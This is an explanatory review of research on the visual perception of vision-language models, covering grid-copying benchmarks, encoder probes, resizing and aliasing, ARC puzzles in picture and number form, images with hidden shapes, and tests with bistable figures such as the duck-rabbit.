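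Comparing the two measures shows that errors cluster in particular grids. Gemini-3-Flash got 99.2% of cells right on 12 by 12 grids. If its errors were independent, it would have copied only 0.992¹⁴⁴ ≈ 31% of the grids perfectly, but it copied 69.7% perfectly. Gemini-3-Pro copied 47.3% of the 20 by 20 grids perfectly, and in the rest it got only about 70% of cells right on average. Zhang, Li and colleagues judge that the larger model did worse at this size because Gemini-3-Flash had higher cell accuracy. But Gemini-3-Flash copied none of the 20 by 20 grids perfectly, so Gemini-3-Pro is clearly better for anyone who needs the whole table.

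Bunched errors are consistent with a model losing track of its position in the grid, as are several other results. On the harder grids, GPT-5-mini stayed accurate only near the top left corner, where its answer begins. In two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy fell from left to right and then down the grid, following the order in which they wrote out the cells. Both were close to chance once grids reached 12 by 12. Adding colours helped in some cases, even though it makes guessing harder. Qwen's cell accuracy on 6 by 6 grids rose from 70% with three colours to 82% with ten. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a varied grid offers more landmarks, whereas in a repetitive one many patches look alike and the model confuses their positions.

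(One pair of figures in the paper cannot be right. It reports that Qwen copied no 4 by 4 grid perfectly yet got 96.6% of cells right, but a single error in every 16-cell grid would already reduce cell accuracy to 93.75%.)

### What a probe can prove

To find out whether the encoder preserves the colours, Zhang, Li and colleagues used probes, small models trained on a network's internal activity. They froze the encoder, took its 1,024 vectors before the connector merged them, and arranged them as a 32 by 32 map. They resized the map to match the grid and trained a two-layer classifier to name the colour at each position. They trained the classifier on 8,000 grids and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

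The probe copied every 32 by 32 grid perfectly with InternVL's encoder and 96.2% of them perfectly with Qwen's, where its cell accuracy rounded to 100%. The complete models were near chance even on 12 by 12 grids, which have about a seventh as many cells. The probes began to fail only when several cells shared a patch. At 64 by 64, their cell accuracy was 69.3% for InternVL and 54.8% for Qwen. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the gap between probe and model "digital agnosia", after the neurological condition in which patients whose eyes work cannot recognise what is in view.

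A successful probe shows that the encoder's output contains the information and that a small model can extract it. The probe's score depended on the encoder, so the probe did not simply supply the answer itself. Cell accuracy at 32 by 32 was only 75.4% with Qwen's encoder as it was before training within the VLM.

This does not prove that the language model could have used the same information. The probe had 8,000 practice grids, while the full model had only written instructions. The researchers also resized the map, which gave the probe the grid's size and every cell's location, so it never had to count rows or keep its place while writing. And because the probe took its input before the merging step, some of the loss could occur in the connector. A failed probe would be even weaker evidence, because a larger one might succeed.

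Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested the connector directly in two small open models. They trained probes on both sides of it for two of their tasks, overlapping circles and crossing lines, and every probe scored above 99%. The information therefore passed through the connector, but the complete models scored only 33% and 38% at counting the crossings, where guessing gives 33%.

A training experiment from November 2026 suggests that the fault lies in the match between the encoder and the language model, not in the language model alone. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked models for the row and column of a marked cell on a game board. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right 23.3% of the time from an image and 83.3% when it received the same board as text. The researchers then trained only the vision module on reading boards, and the score from images rose to 90.8%. Because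 the language model had not changed, it must already have been able to use positions when they arrived in a suitable form. The training also raised success on a maze game the model had not practised, from 13.8% to 67.1%.

A vision-language model can locate an object and still fail a test because of the form its answer must take. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 200 photographs, asking which of nine regions contained a named object. The model was right 68.5% of the time when the regions were described in English, such as "top left", but only 20.0% of the time when the same regions were given as pixel coordinates, not far above the 11.1% expected from guessing. When the question supplied a coordinate and asked which object was there, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. The answer format also changed which model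 scored higher. Qwen3-VL-4B and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B tied when the regions had English names, but the older model led by 39 points with pixel coordinates, and the newer one led by 54 points with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. A wrong written answer is therefore weak evidence about a model's vision unless the tester has also tried another answer format.

### Patch boundaries and larger models

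The position of patch boundaries affects what an encoder retains, but mainly in dense grids. A 32 by 32 grid puts exactly one cell in each patch, and probe accuracy has a local peak there. It has another at 48 by 48, where three cells fit across every two patches. Cells wholly inside one patch are the easiest for the probe to recover, cells that touch a boundary are harder, and cells cut by a boundary are the hardest. Accuracy is lower at 64 by 64 than at 62 by 62 or 65 by 65, even though each patch holds four complete cells, because every cell touches a boundary, while the other two grids have some cells in the interior of a patch.

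None of this explains the early failures, because Qwen3-VL-8B gets more than a quarter of the cells wrong even in a 6 by 6 grid, where each cell contains at least sixteen whole patches. Patch boundaries matter more for a drawing with lines a few pixels apart, since a small shift of the picture can change whether two lines fall in one patch or two.

Larger models do better in some families and worse in others. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 62.4% cell accuracy on 12 by 12 grids, compared with 35.0% for the 8B model. Both use the same type of encoder, so the larger language model probably accounts for the gain. In InternVL3.5, the 38B model has a larger language model than the 14B model and also a larger encoder, with 6 billion parameters instead of 300 million. Probe accuracy at 64 by 64 rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, but the complete model's cell accuracy on 12 by 12 grids fell from 46.2% to 39.6%. The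 better encoder did not help, presumably because the smaller one had already captured everything in a 12 by 12 grid.

### Symbols and squares

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking to copy fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, each with between 24 and 94 cells filled. Levental made two images of each grid. One used typed characters, with a full stop for an empty cell and a # for a filled one. The other showed filled cells as solid black squares without gridlines, so neighbouring squares merged into larger shapes. Both were image files, so the encoder had to process the typed characters as pixels too.

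The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of cells reported as filled that really are filled, and recall R is the share of filled cells that the model reports as filled. For Claude on black squares, P was 34.5% and R was 25.9%, which gives an F1 score of 29.6%. Accuracy would be misleading because most cells were empty. The published figures imply that about 27% of all cells were filled, so a blank answer would have been right for 73%. On black squares, Claude's accuracy was 66.9%, ChatGPT's was 65.9% and Gemini's was 73.3%, so none clearly did better than a blank answer.

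Levental added two further versions for three of the grids. One used the typed characters for a black and a white square, and the other put a small 1 or 0 inside each drawn square. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Typed . and # | Black squares | Typed square characters | Squares with digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
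| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 76.6 | 85.7 |

The first two columns cover all fifteen grids and the last two cover only three.

The three models made different errors on the black squares. Claude reported too few and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT reported too many, with 112 to 133 in grids that had 78 to 94, and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters. Gemini was the best of the three on sparse grids, with an average F1 score of 68%, but on denser ones it repeated the same L-shaped pattern regardless of the image. That pattern looks orderly, so a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt it.

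Levental proposes that these models behave as if they had two routes for visual information, an accurate one for anything they can recognise as text and a vague one for everything else. The table partly supports this, because adding text improved the scores of all three models. Levental claims that digits made ChatGPT worse, but his own figures show that it scored 59.6%, 51.5% and 48.4% with digits on the three grids in question, and about 44%, 30% and 30% without. Digits helped ChatGPT less than they helped the other two models.

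*Grid2Matrix* provides stronger evidence against the two-route theory. Its coloured cells contain no text, yet Gemini-3-Pro copied every 12 by 12 grid perfectly and GPT-5.2 copied 94.3% of them, so models don't need text to place cells accurately. One difference from Levental's grids is the number of visible borders. With three random colours, neighbouring cells match a third of the time, and a change of colour marks the border between the rest. If 27% of cells are black and the rest white, neighbours match about 61% of the time even in a random arrangement, and Levental deliberately included clusters. Typed characters have gaps around them, which separate every cell. But borders can't be the whole explanation, since gridlines raised Claude's F1 score only from 29.6% to 32.6%.

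Another possibility is that models keep track of things more easily when they can name them. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that VLMs match shapes and faces much better when they have names for them, and that teaching a model arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes improves its performance. Training on the matching task itself worked even better and did not depend on names. In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a related effect when they put a random word in each cell of an empty table, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy at counting rows and columns from 26% to 53%. All these results are compatible with the idea that a model keeps its place better when each cell contains something distinctive, whether or not it is text. A # or a red cell next to a blue one is distinctive, but the middle of a black region is not.

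Levental's experiment is too small to show which of these explanations is right. He ran each condition once, except for a second Gemini trial that went worse, which he left out of the main results. He also used the companies' websites, which may compress or resize an uploaded picture without notice, and did not allow the models to write code.

### What resizing can erase

Many encoders accept only certain image sizes, so software shrinks larger pictures first. Shrinking cannot explain why the models copied grids of black squares less accurately than grids typed with #. If a 15 by 15 grid shrinks to 336 pixels across, each square is still about 22 pixels wide. The strokes of a # are much thinner, so shrinking would degrade them first.

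Shrinking an image can change the number of thin, closely spaced lines in it. Suppose a row of 48 pixels contains 16 black lines, each one pixel wide and followed by two white pixels. The black pixels are numbers 0, 3, 6 and so on. A program shrinks the row to 12 pixels by keeping every fourth one, numbers 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 44. Of these, only 0, 12, 24 and 36 are black. The small image therefore has four evenly spaced lines instead of 16, and a model that answers "four" has described its input correctly.

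When an image is shrunk, a pattern too fine for the new pixels turns into a coarser one that wasn't in the original, an effect called aliasing. A pattern is preserved only if its repeats are more than two new pixels apart. Here each new pixel is as wide as four old ones, so the lines would have to be more than eight old pixels apart, but they are only three apart.

Well-designed software averages neighbouring pixels before discarding any. With black as 0 and white as 255, averaging each group of four in the example gives 127.5, 191.25, 191.25 and 127.5. The four false lines remain, but at a quarter of the original contrast. A filter that averages over a wider area removes them almost entirely, leaving an even grey with no false pattern to count. Both methods lose the sixteen real lines.

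A single line can disappear as well. If a drawing is 4,096 pixels wide and a program keeps every eighth pixel to reduce it to 512, a vertical line two pixels wide has a one-in-four chance of appearing in the smaller image. Losing one edge was enough to make Waltz's kind of program reject an ordinary cube. Attackers can exploit the same dependence on size to hide one picture inside another.

### Puzzles as pictures and as numbers

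The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known reasoning test that François Chollet introduced in 2019, also uses coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 by 30 cells. A model can receive the grids as pictures or as lists of numbers, with one number for each colour.

Models solve far more puzzles when they receive them as numbers rather than pictures. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested both formats on 480 puzzles of a simpler kind. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% as numbers and 5.6% as pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 60.2% to 5.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.0% to 4.2%. People who saw the pictures solved 73%. People find pictures easier than numbers, because a rotated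 shape is hard to spot in a list of digits.

A model can score low on picture puzzles and still understand some of them. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each rule in words. When the models could run code, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the picture puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. When the puzzles were given as numbers, a correct grid did not always reflect the intended rule, and about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. Some rules in the number condition depended on the digits themselves. In one puzzle, Gemini sorted shapes by size and broke ties using the number that stood for their colour, an arbitrary code that does not appear in the picture.

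Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, tested finding a rule and applying it separately on 400 ARC puzzles. When o4-mini worked out the rule from pictures and applied it to numbers, it solved 45.5%, compared with 42.5% when it used numbers throughout. When it applied the same rules to pictures, it solved only 25.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. Shapes are easier to find in a picture because it keeps vertical neighbours together, whereas in a list they may be 30 numbers apart. Writing the answer requires the exact position of every cell, which was also the information lost in the copying tests.

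Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had GPT-4o describe each picture separately before trying to solve the puzzle, which raised its score on a set of small ARC puzzles from 8% to 20%. They examined 44 failures without the description step and attributed 39 to misperceived pictures. They credit the whole improvement to better perception, but the descriptions also gave the model more text to reason with, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A second experiment, on another kind of puzzle, is more persuasive. A weak model solved 34.5% of the puzzles when it worked from its own descriptions and 82.5% when it worked from GPT-4o's.

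A model can solve many of these puzzles from pictures. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer only on ARC puzzles drawn as images, then trained it further on each new puzzle's examples. It solved 60.4% of the original ARC test, close to average human performance. The model answers with an image, so it never has to turn positions into words.

Beger and colleagues note that nearly all ARC evaluations, including those in the ARC Prize competition, supply the grids as numbers rather than pictures. After the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues tested a preview version of o3 on a semi-private set of 100 ARC puzzles. It solved 76% at its low-effort setting and 88% at its high-effort setting. A high score on grids supplied as numbers is not evidence about vision. These scores also can't be compared directly with o3's 5.6% on pictures, which comes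 from different puzzles and a later version of the model. That 5.6% isn't evidence that newer models would fail on pictures, either.

### Code, enlargement and labels

An ordinary program can easily read a 9 by 9 grid in a 512-pixel image by checking the colour at the centre of each cell, at about 28, 85 and 142 pixels and so on in each direction. A VLM that can write and run code could therefore avoid the problem. In Beger and colleagues' test, access to Python raised o3's score on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%, but with it Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 6.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which would make a program sample the wrong positions and return a wrong table. When Gemini 3 Thinking tried to write code in Levental's experiment, against his instructions, its program classified every cell as empty.

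Cropping and enlarging should help most when cells are very small. Cutting a 20 by 20 grid into quarters and enlarging each one doubles the width of a cell from 26 to 51 pixels. It also reduces the number of cells in each answer from 400 to 100. This is probably the greater benefit, because Gemini-3-Flash copied 97.3% of 9 by 9 grids perfectly but no 20 by 20 grids. Enlargement alone did little in the 2024 tests, and it can't restore lines that resizing has already removed unless the software works from the original file.

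Labels along the edge of the image are a simpler aid. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues added row and column numbers to their game boards, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy at locating a cell rose from 23.3% to 75.4%. Most of its difficulty had been in counting rows and columns.

The newest models in that study need labels much less. GPT-6.1 located the marked cell 89.7% of the time without labels and 97.9% with them, compared with 99.2% from text. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 97.0%, 99.9% and 100% in the same three conditions. In Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, GPT-6.1 solved 81.3% of levels from images and 85.3% from text when it could see the board after every few moves, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better from images than from text. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that planning now limits these two models more than vision does. Their location questions concern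 one cell at a time, so the results do not show whether either model could copy a 32 by 32 grid. But an illusion figure usually has a few large parts, and a current leading model that misjudges one has probably still located its lines. A tester using a small open model should first check on a control image that the model can locate the lines.

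## Pictures that appear only at another scale

The models in the last section lost track of small parts of an image. Models can also miss a larger shape that the parts form together. In a typical example, an AI-generated image shows a village with ordinary houses, trees and snow, but its light and dark areas also form a face. People find the face by squinting or stepping back, whereas the VLMs that researchers tested between 2024 and early 2026 usually described only the village.

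### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, stripes that repeat every two pixels have a frequency of 500 cycles per image, and a row of houses spaced 50 pixels apart has a frequency of 20. A face that fills the picture consists mainly of a few large light and dark areas, so its frequencies are largely below ten cycles per image. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a chosen limit, and blurring is a simple way to do this.

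Suppose a row of eight pixels has these brightness values, with 0 for black and 255 for white:

20, 140, 20, 140, 60, 180, 60, 180

The row looks striped, because most neighbours differ by 120. The right half is also 40 units lighter than the left on average, but the stripes make this hard to notice. Replacing each pair of neighbours with its average gives:

80, 80, 80, 100, 120, 120, 120

The stripes are gone, and a dark area is now next to a light one. A hybrid image, like the one of Einstein and Monroe, combines the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another.

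Stepping back has a similar effect. An image 20 cm wide spans about 23 degrees of a person's view from 50 cm away, but only 2.3 degrees from 5 m. The two-pixel stripes go from 22 cycles per degree to 218, and 20/20 vision resolves only about 30. A face with five cycles across the image goes from 0.2 cycles per degree to 2.2, which is still easy to resolve, and people are more sensitive to faint contrast at 2.2 than at 0.2. Squinting also helps because it blurs the picture.

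Squinting or moving back to see a hidden picture takes time. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people on pictures with hidden letters, digits and Chinese characters. With no time limit, all ten squinted and moved back without being told to, and they read about 99% of the pictures. When each picture appeared for only one second, they read 60%.

### Hiding a shape in a scene

Most of the recent test pictures come from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates an image from a written description. An add-on called ControlNet makes the light and dark areas of the scene follow a guide picture, such as the silhouette of a cat. A strength setting controls how closely the scene follows the guide. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used strengths of 1.2 to 1.4 because people could not find the hidden content below that range and the scenes looked unnatural above it.

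*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, an early dataset of this kind. (A later dataset of visual illusions has the same name.) The 2024 dataset contains about 32,500 images that combine 11 types of scene with the shapes of everyday objects, company logos and emoji. People identified 96% to 97% of the shapes in a sample, but they had seen worked examples first, so Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with the models' scores. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and several open ones, named 10% to 30% of the shapes from a list of options. The emoji belonged to only six categories, so guessing would give about 17% on that part. Nearly every model was better at naming the scene than the shape, and showing the models a few solved examples made little difference.

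In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) hid digits, clothes and animals in scenes and tested the effect of a filter that blurred each image heavily, turned it grey and sharpened what remained. They also trained some models on several thousand hidden pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. With 11 options, including "no illusion", guessing would give about 9%.

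| | Digits | Clothes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 16.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o, blurred images | 68.0 | 48.7 | 84.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 32.6 |
| BLIP-2, blurred images | 40.2 | 45.2 | 93.7 |
| CLIP | 15.3 | 13.9 | 42.6 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 21.2 | 44.8 | 85.5 |
| CLIP after training | 91.8 | 83.9 | 94.4 |
| People | 96.7 | 74.6 | 93.0 |

BLIP-2 is an older open VLM. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and many VLMs use its vision encoder. Blurring helped all three models, but on digits it didn't help LLaVA, which appears to have given the same answer every time. Rostamkhani and colleagues report that BLIP-2 outperformed people on blurred animals. The margin was 0.7 points, which is less than one of the 110 pictures each person judged.

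### Shrinking the picture

Software that averages pixels before shrinking an image also removes fine detail. Li and colleagues tested this on HC-Bench, a set of 112 images with hidden words or objects. Their abstract reports accuracies of 0% to 5.36% for the original images and above 99% after shrinking them to between 32 and 128 pixels. The lower range covers only direct questions. When a model failed, the researchers asked again with a hint that named the answer, such as by asking whether the image contained a cat silhouette, and one model then reached 10.71% on objects. In the full results, the scores for words and objects after shrinking ranged from 91% to 100%, and only five of the eleven models exceeded 99% overall.

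The improvement is still enormous, but HC-Bench has no control images without hidden content. The paper does not make clear whether some of the high scores include answers given after a hint. If they do, a model could have earned credit by agreeing with the question. The recommended range of sizes also comes from a single image containing the words "New York". On the same image, the researchers tried to imitate squinting by changing brightness, contrast and edges. This almost never worked, and they concluded that squinting does not help VLMs. However, none of these changes blurred the image, so the test did not reproduce the loss of fine detail that squinting causes.

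Shrinking does not help every model. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) ran HC-Bench on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, and found that shrinking the images to 64 pixels cut its accuracy from 17.0% to 2.7%. Their method reached 98.2% by giving the model the original image and six altered versions, one at a time, but they counted an image as correct if any of the seven answers was right, and a user who does not know the answer cannot pick out the right one that way.

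Tu and colleagues gave models several versions at once and required a single answer. Their method makes three blurred copies of a 1,000-pixel image. The strongest blur keeps only patterns of up to 6 cycles across the image, and the mildest keeps up to 25. The software then shrinks the copies to between 10% and 40% of their original width, places each on a white background and supplies them with the original. These are the results from March 2026, in per cent:

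| Model | Clean characters | Hidden in noise | Noise, with copies | Hidden in a scene | Scene, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 9.3 | 62.9 | 3.3 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 25.8 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.2 | 58.6 | 3.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 16.7 | 87.3 | 3.8 | 77.2 |

People read 99.5% of the characters in noise and 99.0% of those in scenes, after the researchers removed the pictures in which the generator had destroyed the character. The table shows how large the problem was in early 2026. The companies have since released newer models, which may or may not have the same problem.

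The models did worst on the largest characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4% of the small characters hidden in noise but only 1.7% of the large ones. Unfamiliar writing explains little of this gap, since Gemini read 91.4% of the large characters on a plain background. The choice of characters could still account for part of it, because nearly three-quarters of the large ones were Chinese and the small ones appeared in strings such as "24681357".

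Blurring and shrinking both contributed to the improvement. Qwen3-VL-8B read 77.2% of large hidden characters with the full method, 42.8% when the copies were only blurred, and 31.8% when they were only shrunk. A pen stroke 100 pixels wide crosses about six of the encoder's 16-pixel patches, but at a tenth of the size it fits inside one. The model may therefore benefit from receiving the character at a more familiar size as well as from losing the distracting texture.

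The original image has to stay in the input alongside the extra copies. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMStar, a set of ordinary questions about images, fell from 71.0% to 25.5% without the original, but only to 68.0% with it. The extra copies nearly tripled the amount of input and raised the time per image from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

Faint outlines are harder to recover than words. For *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid outlines and four-letter strings in 6,000 images at three strengths and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B in September 2026. The model named 6.3% of the outlines in the original images, 19.4% after shrinking and 33.3% with Tu and colleagues' copies. Shrinking worked much better on text at the highest strength, where the model read 82.9% of the strings, but it read only 9.1% at the lowest strength. The lowest strength was 1.0, below the level at which Li and colleagues found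 that people could see anything, so people may also fail on some of these images.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the guide picture from the finished scene. The VLM named 60.2% of the outlines from these reconstructions. The network had learned from one type of ControlNet, and its advantage over blurring did not always hold for other types. For one of these, the VLM named 4.8% of the outlines from the reconstructions and 22.6% from the blurred copies. To work on any hidden picture, a method therefore probably needs either broader training or a general filter.

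Some of the success with words comes from guessing. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with anagrams made of the same letters, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 points, depending on the method. Rearranging the letters also changes the shape of the whole word, so guessing may not explain the entire drop. Still, to test whether a model can make out the letters, testers should use strings that are not words.

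### Shape and texture

Researchers had noticed that image classifiers favour fine detail before VLMs existed. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Image classifiers of the time mostly followed the texture, whereas people mostly followed the shape. According to Hemmat and colleagues, later work found that encoders trained on large collections of captioned images, including CLIP, rely more on shape, and that a prompt can make a VLM rely on shape even more. They also point out that the process that made the 2019 pictures damaged many of the shapes, so people could not recognise a substantial fraction of them.

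A VLM can name both the cat and the elephant, whereas a classifier has to choose one, so a VLM's failure to name a hidden cat is different from a preference for texture. A prompt may change which of two visible features a model reports without helping it find a shape it has missed. When Tu and colleagues asked models to imagine squinting or viewing the image from far away, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 25.8% to 24.0% on characters hidden in noise and rose from 5.2% to 6.1% on characters hidden in scenes.

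Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models could match plainly visible shapes. They showed a shape in one panel and asked which of three others contained the same shape. When the matching shape had a different texture and orientation, every model scored below 80%, compared with nearly 100% for people and 33% for guessing. The models did better with silhouettes of nameable things, such as birds or cars, than with abstract shapes.

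In another experiment, one VLM described each panel separately and a second chose the match from the descriptions alone. The second VLM did about as well as it did when given the image, or slightly worse. This suggests the models used little information about a shape beyond what they could put into words. Much simpler networks trained directly on the matching task reached high accuracy, so Eppel and colleagues blame the VLMs' training more than the task's difficulty.

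Training can improve accuracy on hidden images, but the amount and kind of training matter. Rostamkhani and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on hidden digits from 15.3% to 91.8%. Tu and colleagues used a lighter method, training a small set of weights added to Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 hidden characters. The model's accuracy rose only from 11.6% to 22.9%, and it got no better at finding hidden animals. Tu and colleagues conclude that training alone cannot reliably solve the problem, but two passes through a small dataset are too little to establish that.

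### Structure that no small area reveals

A hidden face is large, but local clues such as an eye or the curve of a chin can help identify it. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) designed the test in *TopoPerception* to exclude such clues. They used topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a figure is in one piece and how many holes it has. A small gap can split a figure in two, but nobody can tell whether it does without following the rest of the figure. Programs that checked one junction at a time had the same difficulty with the gears and the Penrose triangle.

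The test images are maze-like patterns of three topological types, and the easiest are on a grid of 29 by 29 pixels. Every image comes with the same question and five options, two of which are never correct. In results reported in November 2025 for seven models on 300 of the easiest images, accuracy ranged from 12.0% for o3 to 33.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing at random among all five options would give 20%, and always choosing the same one of the three answers that can be correct would give 33.3%. Each model's answers had almost the same distribution for all three types of image, so the images had little or no effect on the answers.

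Zhou and colleagues also found that each company's stronger reasoning models scored lower, and they suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with vision. A simpler explanation is that the ranking reflects preferences for certain answer letters more than differences in vision. If a model's answers do not depend on the image, its expected accuracy is one-third of the share of its answers that fall on the three options that were sometimes correct. By this rule, o3's 12% accuracy means that it chose one of those three about 36% of the time, and it did strongly favour an option that was never correct.

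The test has no human scores, and people might also need time to trace the patterns. An encoder with 16-pixel patches would also divide a 29-pixel image into only about four patches unless software enlarged it first. The results still show that these models could not do the task as given, but not why.

Blurring can reveal a hidden face by removing detail, but it would not help with a maze, because it could remove a one-pixel gap and change the correct answer. Both tasks may require a system to use the whole image.

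### Missing or ignored

A VLM may fail to report a hidden face for two main reasons. Its encoder may not pass on the coarse form, or the form may reach the language model, which then gives more weight to the scene.

Tu and colleagues favour the explanation that fine detail distracts the model. They examined attention, the weights that control how much each part of an image contributes to a model's output, in a CLIP-type encoder. With plain characters, nearly all of the most heavily weighted regions lay on the character. With hidden characters, the share fell to 59.6%, then rose to 73.7% after blurring and to 88.3% after blurring and shrinking. These figures fit their explanation, but more than half of the strongest attention was on the character even in the unaltered hidden-character pictures, so poor attention to the right area is unlikely to be the whole cause. Blurring also makes the character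 easier to detect, which could itself attract more attention.

Several models in Li and colleagues' test scored zero even when a hint named the hidden object. This is evidence against the idea that the language model receives the hidden form but doesn't use it, because the hint should then have helped. Testing prompts cannot rule out that fine detail distracts the encoder, because in most VLMs the encoder processes the image without using the question. If most of the encoder's output represents roofs and windows, the language model cannot obtain a coarser version.

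Hemmat and colleagues tested CLIP more directly, using some scenes for training and others for testing. A linear probe, the simplest kind, identified 22.4% of the hidden shapes, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they trained all of CLIP, accuracy reached 73.0%, so the pixels contain enough information and a network of this design can learn to extract it. Before that training, CLIP's output contained some information about the shapes, but not in a form that a linear probe could read well. A more powerful probe might have found more, particularly in the separate patch vectors that most VLMs use.

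Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the loss is built into the usual design, because a VLM turns the image into a form suited to language before it starts to reason. They write the error in the final answer as

error ≤ L × (encoder loss + connector loss)

where L is a constant that depends on the task. This formula sets a maximum for the error, so it cannot prove that any error must occur. Their stronger point is that if two different images produce identical vectors, no amount of later reasoning can tell them apart. That is true, but it has to be shown for the images in question, and the colour grids in the last section gave the opposite result: a probe recovered nearly every cell that the full model got wrong.

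The evidence best fits an encoder that weakens the coarse form without erasing it. Blurring would then help by removing the competing detail before encoding, and full training would help by changing what the encoder passes on. A stricter test would train probes on the patch vectors of an unaltered VLM, before and after the connector, and test them on hidden shapes in new scenes. High accuracy at both points would mean the fault lies in how the language model uses the vectors, while a sharp drop after the connector would mean it lies in the connector.

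## How a model settles on one reading

Blurring can reveal a face hidden in a village because the two are at different scales, but it does not help with the duck-rabbit, in which the same few lines form both animals. A VLM that answers "a duck" may have missed the rabbit completely, or its internal activity may have contained evidence for both animals. Researchers have tried to find out which, mostly with small open models whose activity they can inspect.

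### What people do

People see one reading of a bistable image at a time. If they keep looking, the two readings alternate at seemingly random intervals. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) summarises the main explanations. Expectation influences which reading people see first. For example, people usually see real boxes from above, which may favour the same reading of a Necker cube. The leading explanation for switching is fatigue, in which the neural connections that produce one reading weaken with use until the other reading takes over. Random brain activity and shifts of attention may also contribute, and people can partly control the switching.

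*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* cites studies in which people's reports changed when the picture was turned slightly or when they looked at a different part of it. Context such as the season can also have an effect, since people are more likely to see the rabbit in the duck-rabbit picture at Easter. The picture and the context have partly independent effects that roughly add up. When a picture disappears and comes back, people often see it the same way as before.

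### Twelve models and 29 pictures

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch ran the first broad test of vision-language models on ambiguous images. Their 29 images included several versions of the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube, the Rubin vase (which can also be seen as two faces in profile) and a drawing of a woman who looks either young or old. They applied 121 changes of brightness, tint, resolution and orientation to each image, making 3,509 pictures in all. They tested 12 models from six families.

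For their main results, they compared the probabilities that each model gave to two labels. If the log probability is −4.5 for "a vase" and −7.8 for "two faces", the vase's share is

e^(−4.5) / (e^(−4.5) + e^(−7.8)) ≈ 96%

Averaged over the models, "two faces" received 64%, "a cube seen from above" 62%, "duck" 61% and "young woman" 51%. These averages are moderate partly because individual models had strong preferences in opposite directions. Brightness, tint and resolution had little effect on most models, but rotation often had a large effect.

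The language model seems to have a large influence on the choice. BLIP-2 comes in versions with the same image-and-caption training but different language models. The preferences of the version that uses the language model Flan-T5 had a correlation of only 0.41 to 0.52 with those of the two versions that use OPT. Its correlation with InstructBLIP, which also uses Flan-T5, was 0.96. (InstructBLIP is built on BLIP-2, so the two have more in common than a language model.)

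However, some of these preferences were for particular words rather than for a reading of the picture. One picture shows either a grimacing face or a beggar. The face received 26% with the original labels and 94% with synonyms, including "panhandler". A language model gives a rare word like that a low probability whatever the picture shows. Most models also showed similar preferences when an extreme tint or brightness setting turned the picture a single colour. A label's score alone therefore cannot show what information a model got from the image.

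Three versions of CLIP, which differ in patch size or training data, gave exactly the same probabilities. This looks like an error in the code, such as loading one model three times, because separately trained networks almost never produce identical numbers. Panagopoulou and colleagues instead attribute the match to the models' common architecture.

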